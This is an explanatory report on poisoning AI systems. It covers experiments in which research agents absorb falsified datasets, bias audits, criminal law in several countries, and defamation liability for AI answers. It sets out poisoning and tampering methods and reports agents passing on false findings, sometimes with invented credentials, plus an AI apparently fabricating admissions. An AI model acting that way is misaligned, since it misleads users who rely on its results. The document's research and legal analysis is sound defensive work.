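A mirrored test on the live web would spread false stories about real people. Researchers can avoid this by showing the planted material only to the system they are testing, as the Cornell researchers did by intercepting search results.

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI agents that carry out research would find a falsified dataset and draw false conclusions from it. They altered copies of real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and uploaded them to private areas of four data-sharing sites. To keep the false data out of public view, they ran software between the agents and the sites that changed the search results so that the private datasets looked public to the agents.

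One researcher falsified the data, and another independently wrote the research questions, none of which mentioned a dataset. They gave the questions to three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) in 450 runs. In 49.6% of the runs, the agent's results included false findings without any warning. The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 6.0%. Some gave the data false credentials, such as calling it a pre-registered study, meaning that its researchers had published their plan in advance.

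The experiment was also close to a mirrored test. Each dataset had one version that contradicted what the real data supported and another that exaggerated it. The contradicting versions succeeded at least partly in 60.4% of runs and the exaggerating ones in 58.2%. With 225 runs in each direction, the 95% interval for the 2-point gap runs from about −7 to 11 points, which is too wide to support Gyevnár and colleagues' conclusion that the direction makes no difference.

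Neither version consistently favored one political side either. The contradicting version of the hiring data showed discrimination getting worse, while the contradicting version of the traffic data showed Philadelphia police stopping Black drivers less often. If an agent accepted left-leaning claims more readily, the effects could cancel out in the total. The researchers also report no significant difference between subjects, but a comparison with 45 runs in each direction per subject could easily miss an 18-point gap.

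Depending on the subject, the poisoning fully succeeded in between 35.6% of runs (self-driving cars) and 68.9% (the effect of AI on people's motivation). The researchers think this was partly because some of their questions encouraged more scepticism than others. A mirrored test therefore needs very closely matched stories and questions, since even a modest mismatch might produce an 18-point gap.

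This kind of simulation is less realistic than a real attack. The agents were told to search with the researchers' software first, although spot checks suggested they would have looked for datasets anyway. It can still be useful for testing defences. In a second set of runs, the researchers had the agents check each dataset's origin and compare it with related data. With these checks, the attack never fully succeeded, and the agents flagged the false data in 77.3% of runs.

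Researchers can also simulate training poisoning by training their own models. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones, to separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of reading more about the subject. When they asked eight models a direct question, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in a game where the models had to use what they had learned, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A mirrored test that uses only direct questions could therefore greatly overstate the effect on a system's decisions.

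### Finding bias without planting anything

An audit can often answer the question about bias more directly. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers made a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. These are the shares of each group that the programs got wrong:

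| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, did not show these differences. The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African portraits alone, which were more uniform and included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. The pattern remained, and every South African portrait that Microsoft's program got wrong was of a darker-skinned woman.

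The researchers did not establish why the programs failed. They suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. But they had not introduced the bias themselves, and others could repeat the measurement. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits, describes a follow-up that tested whether companies had narrowed the gaps.

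*ImageNet Roulette*, by the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford, was closer to a stunt. It used a model trained on the "person" categories of ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled images. In September 2019 people began posting photographs of themselves with the labels it gave them, which included racist terms and "rape suspect". Paglen calls the project a provocation. He and Crawford told Euronews that the offensive descriptions came solely from ImageNet's categories.

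Anyone could check what the artists said, because ImageNet's labels were public. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, ImageNet's own researchers, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), classed 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people as offensive or potentially offensive. A racial slur is objectionable as a label even if nobody has measured how often each group receives it.

The project showed less about AI products. Barber (2019) points out in Wired that developers rarely use most of these labels. The most widely used part of ImageNet has three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. By training on the "person" categories, the artists probably made offensive labels far more common than they would be in an ordinary product.

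The artwork may also get too much credit for the removal of images from ImageNet. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) reports that the removal followed the artwork's exposure of racist bias. But Yang and colleagues had begun working on ImageNet's fairness in September 2018 and stopped most downloads in January 2019. They announced the removal on September 17, 2019, the day after the artwork returned to wide attention. The publicity may have affected the timing, but the work was already well under way.

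Audits of political bias are harder because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The Dutch data protection authority partly avoided this problem before the October 2025 election by comparing four chatbots with established online voting guides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the user's views matched theirs exactly.

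That is good evidence of unequal treatment, but not of intent or a simple lean to the left or right. The regulator emphasised that nobody had biased the chatbots deliberately, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025).

Two other audits use different standards of comparison, and neither requires a false page. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with real parties' votes. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) is the closest to a mirrored test. It gives a model the same kind of request about one left-wing and one right-wing topic, and another model scores any difference in treatment from 0 to 2.

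Even an audit can affect the answers it measures. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models and varied only what the person asking said about themselves. On the 500 questions that most divided Americans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans this often:

| The person asking says they are | Share of answers closer to Democrats |
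|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By the paper's main measure, the conservative introduction shifted the models' answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. An activist could present this as proof that the models are biased towards the right, because they are easier to push that way. Törnberg and Schimmel think it more likely that the models adapt to whoever they infer is asking, and that answers already on the left have little room to move further left. The models that started furthest left also shifted the most to the right, as expected under this explanation, but six models are too few to settle the question.

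When researchers gave no introduction and asked the models to guess who was asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. 75% of the time, the models also expected that person to want the Democratic answer. An audit that never varies the introduction would not show how differently the same model answers someone introduced as a conservative voter.

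## When poisoning is a computer crime

A Harbour supporter who publishes the crocodile story on a personal website probably commits no computer crime, even if an AI search tool repeats it to the whole town. Using a stolen password to put the story into the tool is almost certainly a computer crime. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws before today's chatbots existed. None of the offences mentions AI, and they depend mainly on whether the person had permission and whether the result counts as damage.

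The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which govinfo publishes in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. In the United Kingdom, prosecutors could use section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* or the false communications offence in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The European Union's Directive 2013/40/EU sets minimum rules that member states write into their own criminal law.

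| Offence | What the person must do | What they must intend or know | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, access clause | Obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access | They intend the access | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases |
| CFAA, damage clause | Cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command that damages a computer | They intend the damage | 1 year, or 10 if the harm is serious enough |
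| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | They know it is unauthorised, and intend to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about it | 10 years |
| Online Safety Act, section 179 | Send a message they know to be false, without a reasonable excuse | They intend non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience | 6 months |
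| Directive 2013/40/EU | Seriously hinder a system, or damage or alter its data, without right | They intend it | Set by each country, but at least 2 years |

The US sentences are for a first offence in ordinary circumstances.

### Publishing a false page

The CFAA's access clause has little bearing on false web pages or posts. Someone who writes on their own website does not enter anyone else's computer, because the AI company's crawler fetches the page. A Reddit user who posts in an open community has permission to use the site.

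The damage clause is harder to rule out because it does not require access. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, the government must prove that the defendant knowingly caused a transmission to a computer and, as a result, intentionally caused damage without authorization. The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

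A prosecutor could argue that the author of the crocodile page deliberately caused the search tool to take in false information. A tool that now gives a false answer has lost some integrity without its owner's consent.

The defence could answer that nothing in the computer is broken. The search index holds an exact copy of the page, and the model summarised it as designed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about access, the Supreme Court remarked that the CFAA's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. On the prosecutor's reading, a restaurant that posted fake reviews of itself for a search engine to find could be committing a federal crime. When a criminal statute remains truly ambiguous, US courts are supposed to choose the reading that favours the defendant.

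The defence has the better argument about retrieval poisoning. Training poisoning is a closer case, because it changes the model's parameters. Poison Fountain's organisers have also announced that they want to damage machine intelligence systems, which would make intent easier to prove. Nobody has shown that their pages harmed a model, but the CFAA also punishes attempts.

The maximum sentence rises to ten years if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding, and for an attempt it includes what the completed offence would have cost. Retraining a large commercial model would cost far more than $5,000. But the organisers could reply that a crawler requests every page it receives, and that the company then chooses to train on it.

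Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act looks broader. The accused does not have to succeed in impairing anything or have a particular computer in mind, and recklessness is enough. Temporary impairment counts, so the section could cover a false page that a search tool repeats for only a day. In a 2002 case about two men accused of hacking the financial company Bloomberg, the High Court ruled that making a computer record the wrong sender of a message impaired the reliability of its data. A prosecutor could argue the same about an index that holds a forged news report.

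The act must also be unauthorised, and the person must know that it is. Under section 17, an act is unauthorised if the person is not responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is. An author who puts a page on their own server is authorised to do so. The Act also covers causing an act, so a prosecutor could argue that the author caused an unauthorised act on the AI company's computer, but the company's own crawler copied the page there with the company's consent. A false edit to Wikipedia is somewhat riskier, because the editor is acting on someone else's computer.

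If a court found that this kind of poisoning broke section 3, people who make poisoning tools could be guilty too. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an article, including electronic data, intending someone to use it in a section 3 offence. That could apply to a service that generates faulty text for other people's websites.

The EU directive is narrower. Its data offence covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, but not adding it. Its system offence covers adding data only if this seriously hinders or interrupts the system. A search tool that repeats a false page is still running normally. The directive sets only a minimum, so a member state's law could go further.

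### Can a machine be an audience?

The false communications offence, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, covers lying rather than computer misuse. Antoniou, of the University of Essex, says its targets include internet trolls. Publishing a web page counts as sending a message for this offence.

The Act defines a likely audience as an individual who would foreseeably encounter the message by reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it. A crawler is not an individual, so it can't be a likely audience. This rarely helps the author, because people can usually read the page too.

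It could matter if only machines receive the text, for example when a website sends Poison Fountain's output to crawlers and its normal pages to everybody else. But the Act also counts individuals who would encounter "a subsequent message forwarding or sharing the content". A prosecutor could argue that an AI answer is such a message, since the user receives the same false information and the Act does not require a human to do the forwarding. The defence could argue that a chatbot composes a new text, often from several pages, and that nobody would ordinarily call this forwarding. The prosecutor's argument works fairly well for a search tool that quotes a page and links to it, but it is much weaker for a model that learned the claim in training and rewords it months later.

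Most hacktivists would not be guilty of this offence anyway, because they do not intend to hurt anybody. The members of r/poisonAI wanted AI systems to look foolish, and a company's embarrassment is not psychological or physical harm to an individual. Recklessness is enough under section 3, but not here. Someone who planted false advice about a medicine, hoping readers would fall ill, could be guilty even if nobody did.

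The crocodile story is harder to judge if its author hoped to distress the mayor. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) points out that the Act does not define non-trivial harm, and that it will be difficult to prove that someone knew a message was false. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, counts 23 prosecutions for false communications.

### Typing into the chat box

A company that offers a public chatbot invites people to type into it, so a charge of unauthorized access is hard to prove. Nathan Van Buren, the defendant in the Supreme Court case, was a police sergeant in Georgia who used a valid password to look up a licence plate for money. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the clause covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who have a bad reason for looking at something they are allowed to see.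 Under this rule, a customer who asks a delivery company's chatbot for a rude poem commits no access offence. A user who tricked a chatbot into revealing other customers' records would be at greater risk of an access charge.

The Court did not decide whether a written rule alone can put part of a computer off limits. A federal district court had considered that question a year earlier in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). The researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which the sites' terms of service forbade. The judge ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under the access clause. The decision does not bind other courts, but under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, federal prosecutors are also not to bring an access case solely over a breach of such terms.

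Neither decision protects a user from the damage clause, because permission to use a chatbot isn't permission to damage it. Companies can sue under the CFAA as well as report a crime, and in 2011 a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit by Pulte Homes, a builder, against a union that had flooded the company with calls and emails during a labour dispute. The court rejected the access claim because anybody was free to contact the company. But it allowed the damage claim to proceed because the flood had stopped Pulte from using its phones and email normally.

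A protest that jams a chatbot could therefore break the law even if the protesters were free to send every message. The same applies to online forms that feed AI tools. If a flood of false tips disabled ICE's tip-processing system, the ten-year maximum sentence would probably apply regardless of the financial loss, because the CFAA has a special rule for government computers used in the administration of justice.

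The law is much less clear about a user who gives dishonest ratings to plant a false fact, as Hillel and colleagues did in the laboratory. The chatbot stays available to everyone, so any damage must be to its integrity. The case for liability is stronger than for a poisoned web page because the user sends the ratings directly to the company's computer, wants them to change the model, and can make it give false answers to people who never saw the original conversation.

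Against that, the company asked for ratings, knows that some will be careless or dishonest, and decides which to use in training. A rating is also an opinion, and it would be strange if an activist committed a crime by clicking thumbs-up on a bad answer when a user with poor judgment could lawfully do the same. This argument is not conclusive, because criminal law often does treat the same act differently depending on intent. The better defence is that the CFAA punishes damage, and a few dishonest ratings among millions may cause none, though a large coordinated campaign could not rely on this defence as easily.

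UK law may be stricter, because a court can find that consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court ruled, under an earlier version of section 3, that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that consent to receive ratings likewise does not cover ratings meant to corrupt a company's model. But five million unwanted emails are easier to recognise as an attack than a few hundred ratings, and the offence also requires that the user knew the act was unauthorised.

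Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay could have argued that they were allowed to teach it things. Microsoft had promised that the bot would get smarter as people chatted with it, so a user might reasonably have thought this was permitted. It is harder to believe that anyone thought Microsoft wanted the bot to learn Holocaust denial.

The EU directive protects users more here. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, say that breaking terms of service should not by itself make access criminal. The data offence could still apply if a court decided that a user who poisons ratings "alters" the model, even though the company retrains it.

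### Altering a product without permission

The person who tampered with Amazon Q would have fewer arguments in their defense, because they used a credential that Amazon had not meant to give them. Under the EU directive, changing the code looks like a clear case of altering data without right.

Their claim that they deliberately made the code defective could still matter in the United States, because the damage clause requires intended damage and, if the claim is true, they did not intend to wipe anyone's computer. But changing the product's code alone arguably impaired its integrity, and Amazon had to respond whether or not the code worked. The claim would help less in the UK, where being reckless about impairing a program is enough. Section 3ZA adds a maximum sentence of 14 years for an unauthorised act that creates a significant risk of serious damage, for example to health services or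 a country's economy. The maximum is life imprisonment if the risk is of death, injury or serious damage to national security. A protester who altered an AI system in a hospital could face that charge even if no patient was hurt.

Insiders are harder to classify. If xAI's account of the "white genocide" episode is right, someone changed Grok's instructions without the required review. An employee who was allowed to open and edit those instructions could cite *Van Buren* to argue that breaking an internal rule did not exceed authorized access, but that argument would not be available to an employee who had to get around a technical lock. The damage clause might apply to either, though a jury would have to accept that the changed instruction impaired the system, since a chatbot that follows a bad instruction is in one sense working correctly.

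These offences don't normally apply to people who alter their own copy of an open model, as Katie Paxton-Fear did in her experiment, because the computer is theirs and the licence allows it. Mithril Security, which made PoisonGPT, had permission to upload files to Hugging Face, so its deceptive upload looks more like a breach of the site's rules than a hack.

### Does good-faith research include a stunt?

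The Justice Department's 2022 policy also tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use the findings primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer.

The Wiz researchers probably meet this standard, because they stopped after gaining control of Amazon's project and reported the problem. The Amazon Q intruder probably doesn't. Even if the code could never have run, letting it reach customers suggests little care to avoid harm, and the intruder also wanted to embarrass Amazon. A hacktivist whose main purpose is political would usually fail the "sole" purpose requirement, even if the stunt revealed something about security.

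The policy does not change the CFAA, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also does not stop states from prosecuting under their own laws or companies from suing. The Computer Misuse Act has no equivalent exception for researchers, so they depend on the owner's consent or on a prosecutor's judgement about the public interest.

### The company's duty to resist poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The Act does not make poisoning an offence, but some attackers can be punished under the directive.

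This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Even then, the rules will not cover most of the chatbots and search summaries that hacktivists target, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Since August 2025, the AI Act has separately required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity. This duty is less specific, and failing to notice a joke on Reddit would probably not breach it.

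If a company neglects either duty, that does not give anyone permission to attack it. But the AI Act might affect a criminal case indirectly. A defendant could argue that lawmakers expect companies to filter what they collect, so a false page is an ordinary hazard of the web. A prosecutor could use the same article to argue that lawmakers regard poisoning as an attack.

### No known prosecutions

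No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU for poisoning an AI system, meaning planting material for it to learn from or read. The same appears to be true of China, where officials have paid the subject more attention. US prosecutors bring cases they describe as AI crime, but the alleged offences can be ordinary ones. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) concerns two former executives accused of lying to investors about an AI education company's finances.

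The closest cases are from China. In one, a Beijing court sent an engineer to prison for deleting 89 terabytes of a company's AI models and training data, according to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The engineer was an insider who destroyed the data to free up server space for personal use.

In March 2026 Shanghai police announced a case against two people who had used AI to produce more than 700,000 false items about carmakers' falling sales. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that they made over 80,000 yuan from the resulting traffic. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, gives the charge as illegal business operations. The suspects used AI to deceive people and do not seem to have tried to deceive an AI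 system.

A trademark dispute came closer to poisoning. A company from Shandong province sued over an advertising link that it said appeared in Baidu's search results. The court found that the company had never confirmed the link existed and had run intensive, repeated searches to make Baidu's AI associate its trademark with another business, then used the result as evidence. The court fined it 100,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the fine, according to Mondaq's *全国初、AIの「幻覚」を悪用した商標権侵害訴訟に10万元の司法制裁*, a Japanese-language summary. The fine was for fabricating evidence and abusing the right to sue, so the company would not have incurred it by manipulating Baidu's AI without going to court.

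### Proposals in China

On March 15, 2026, China's state broadcaster showed how easily marketers could plant a product in AI answers. It used software to write and publish articles about an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9, which supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing". Two hours after the first articles went up, an AI model was describing the wristband as if it were real. After 11 more articles over three days, two models included it in their recommendations, 陈 (Chen, 2026) reported in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*.

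Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, told Chen that Chinese law does not yet classify this practice. Shen thought that flooding a model with false material might count as unfair competition against the AI company. In an interview with 董 (Dong, 2026), *大模型被“投毒”之后，AI时代需要寻找责任的“锚点”*, another lawyer, Zhang Yanlai, said that a firm selling such a service might be guilty of illegal business operations, the charge in the carmakers case, or of assisting online crime.

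Zhang also wants a law that separates data poisoning from legitimate marketing and punishes the use of forged information to manipulate AI. The proposal would treat poisoning as unfair competition, which fits wristband sellers better than protesters, who are not competing for customers. China published a draft cybercrime prevention law for public comment in January, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, but Zhang still saw a need for a clearer definition in March.

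Political poisoning could get a harsher response. According to the Taiwanese news report *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* (聯合新聞網), China's Ministry of State Security warned in April that hostile foreign forces might use AI poisoning to spread political rumours and attack the Communist Party and the government. The ministry called this a threat to national security. A Chinese activist who planted a satirical page about a party official would have reason to fear much worse than a computer misuse charge.

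## Who is liable for a planted falsehood

People can be sued over a false page even if it breaks no criminal law. Suppose an activist's page says that the small-town mayor's crocodile is unlicensed and has eaten a neighbour's dog. Someone copies the story to Reddit, and an AI search tool repeats it to people who look up the mayor. The mayor could try to sue the activist, Reddit and the AI company for defamation, which means harming a person's reputation with a false statement. In the United States, the activist would probably face the most legal risk and Reddit the least, while the AI company's liability is unsettled.

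### The activist

The elements of defamation vary a little between states. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists five for Delaware: the statement is defamatory, the defendant published it to a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party understood that it was defamatory, and it caused injury.

The missing licence and the dead dog would make people think less of the mayor, though keeping a crocodile may be merely eccentric. A false report that a president has died of rabies would be a weaker case, because dying isn't disgraceful. A crawler probably doesn't count as a third party, so for the claim to succeed, a person must have read either the page or the AI's answer.

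Because the mayor is a public official, the mayor must also prove "actual malice". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), this means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with spite. The rule also applies to other public figures, and it protects their critics from liability for honest mistakes. It hardly helps an activist who invented the crocodile story. The person who copied the story to Reddit might have believed it, and would then have a much better defence.

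The activist may also have to pay for harm done by the AI's answer. American courts can hold an author responsible for other people's repetition of a libel if the author intended it or should have expected it. Somebody who planted a page so that an AI would repeat it intended the repetition. No court appears to have applied this rule to an AI answer yet, but if the activist boasted about the plan beforehand, the mayor's lawyers could use the boast as evidence of intent.

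Getting a chatbot to defame the mayor in a private chat is different, because only the activist reads the answer. If the activist then posts a screenshot and presents the accusation as true, the activist has published the accusation.

### When a machine misses the joke

U.S. law protects parody because a statement that no reasonable reader would take as fact is not defamatory. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a jury had found that nobody could reasonably believe a magazine's fake advertisement about the preacher Jerry Falwell. The Supreme Court then refused to let him collect damages for emotional distress instead.

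Readers recognise a joke from its absurd details and from where it appears. Suppose the activist's page also says that the crocodile attends council meetings and has twice voted against a new car park. Few people would believe any of it. An AI tool that reports only that the mayor "keeps an unlicensed crocodile that killed a dog" has preserved the believable part and left out the jokes. WKNA49 did something similar when it rewrote the rabies story as a news report.

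The page could therefore be lawful parody while the AI's answer is defamatory. The activist could argue that people were never meant to believe the story and that the AI left out the joke. This seems a good defence if the page was obviously absurd. It is weaker if the activist worded the page so that the AI would drop the absurd parts, or if dozens of accounts replied as though the story were true.

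An obvious joke is also better criticism, because a company is more embarrassed when its AI repeats as fact a story about a voting crocodile than a plausible one about a missing licence. Germain's line denying that the hot-dog article was satire would have badly damaged a parody defence if the article had accused anyone of wrongdoing.

### The site that hosts the claim

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. The law protects a decision to leave a post up as much as a decision to remove it, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) explains. Reddit would therefore very likely be safe even if it left the crocodile story up after the mayor complained. The law can also protect users who merely repost what someone else wrote, but not the original author.

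Courts have been making this protection less dependable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but not an immunity from being sued. In *Section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Beadon object that the law's main value was getting bad cases dismissed early. Reddit might still win against the mayor, but its legal costs could be higher.

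Tip lines were a favourite target of earlier protests, and one has since been the subject of a lawsuit. Somebody sent false anonymous tips about a man through Tip411, a service that passes tips to the police, and officers confronted him. In 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that Section 230 did not protect the company behind the service, because the man was suing over the design of its product. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog calls the ruling clearly wrong. If other courts follow it, people harmed by false tips may be able to sue the company that runs the tip line as well as the person who sent them.

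### Does Section 230 cover an AI answer?

No American court appears to have held that Section 230 covers an AI answer. The law protects a company from liability for information that somebody else provided, and a chatbot usually writes its own sentences.

The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In March 2026 the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the false statements. Although scammers supplied the idea, the court regarded the generated wording as Meta's. The case later failed under federal securities law, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The blog suggests that Section 230 might still cover an AI that repeats existing material word for word.

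Lawyers disagree about how far Section 230's protection goes. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) argues that AI-generated content gets none. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* says only that Section 230 "may not protect" a company whose AI transforms what users wrote.

An AI company has a better argument against liability when an activist planted the falsehood than when its own system made it up. If a search tool quotes the crocodile page exactly and links to it, the information came from the activist. If the tool paraphrases the page, the company can still say that the activist supplied the accusation, but *Bouck* suggests this may not be enough. If the tool adds that the police are investigating, that detail came from the company.

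### The lawsuits so far

| Case | What the AI allegedly said | Latest known stage, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host was accused of fraud and embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | An activist was involved in the January 6 Capitol riot | Settled in 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | The same activist was accused of sexual assault and had a criminal record | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
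| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The state was suing a solar company | Sent back to state court in January 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Partly survived a motion to dismiss; amended complaint filed in October 2026 |

These cases concern claims the AI allegedly invented, not planted ones. *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says such suits are usually not about "Garbage In, Garbage Out". An AI that repeats a planted page has a source, so the company may seem less careless. But having a source is not a complete defence, because a newspaper that repeats somebody else's libel can normally be sued for it too.

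In *Walters*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, identifies four facts behind the decision: ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, the journalist had a copy of the real complaint, and the journalist soon realised that the summary was wrong.

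The judge also treated Walters as a public figure on gun rights, so Walters needed to prove actual malice and could not. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the judge refused to hold OpenAI responsible for every error merely because it had released a model that makes them. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reads the ruling as implying that any company that takes steps against false output lacks actual malice. That would be very generous to AI companies, since all the large ones take some steps.

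People who read AI search summaries are less suspicious. James Keene, whose work as a prison informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over answers that appeared when people searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth". Google argued that users could have checked the linked Wikipedia page, which did not contain the false claims. Judge Thomas Durkin was not persuaded, because an ordinary person searching Google wants facts and has no particular reason to check them, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). A link would help even less with the crocodile story, since a user who clicked it would find the same false claim.

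Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, settled with Meta after four months. His case against Google continues, but Adams's ruling has limited significance because a Delaware lawsuit survives at this stage if its claims are merely conceivable. Google also accepted, for the purposes of its motion to dismiss, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments relied on Section 230.

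Starbuck's evidence includes a statement by Google's AI that it had given false statements to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly call its AI a habitual liar and then believe this. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was possible. The AI probably made it up, since a language model normally has no record of what it told other people. Starbuck's complaint also quotes the AI as admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disliked, which the AI probably made up too.

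Google's spokesperson offered a different defence when Starbuck sued, saying that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", as PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports. This is a fair answer to somebody who coaxed a chatbot into an insult, but it does not help much when strangers get the false claim by asking an ordinary question.

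### What the company knew

The mayor's biggest difficulty in suing the AI company is proving actual malice. When the company's search tool first repeats the story, nobody there is likely to have heard of the crocodile. Failing to check a page is careless, but a public official has to prove more than carelessness.

A complaint can change this. Keene says Google received three complaints in May and June 2025 and apologised each time. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the amended suit accuses Google of publishing false claims until at least late September 2026. Starbuck began complaining publicly in December 2023. If a company keeps repeating a specific accusation after learning it is false, the mayor has a much stronger argument for reckless disregard. A company that corrects the answer quickly, as DuckDuckGo did with the rabies story, is harder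 to sue successfully.

The neighbour whose dog supposedly died may not have to prove actual malice, because states generally let private people recover damages if the defendant was negligent, meaning it did not take reasonable care. For the same reason, Wolf River Electric may have the strongest of these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of losses, including a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract.

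PPC Land, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in October 2025 that no US court had awarded damages in a defamation case over an AI chatbot. None of the cases in the table is known to have led to an award since.

### The same answer in Munich

A German court might order the AI company to stop repeating the story regardless of what the company knew. On May 28, 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), a warning in the source material was about a different company.

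Google relied on the protection that search engines have in Europe. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is liable only if it fails to act after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. The court ruled that this protection did not apply because an AI Overview is Google's own content. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) quotes the court's description of an overview as "a self-contained statement with independently understandable content". Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that the court also rejected the argument that users can check the links, because a summary would be pointless if they had to.

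German courts can order a defendant to stop making a false statement without proof of fault. On the first day, the mayor could therefore lose in the United States for lack of actual malice but win such an order in Munich. The order would remove the answer but would not settle whether the mayor could recover damages.

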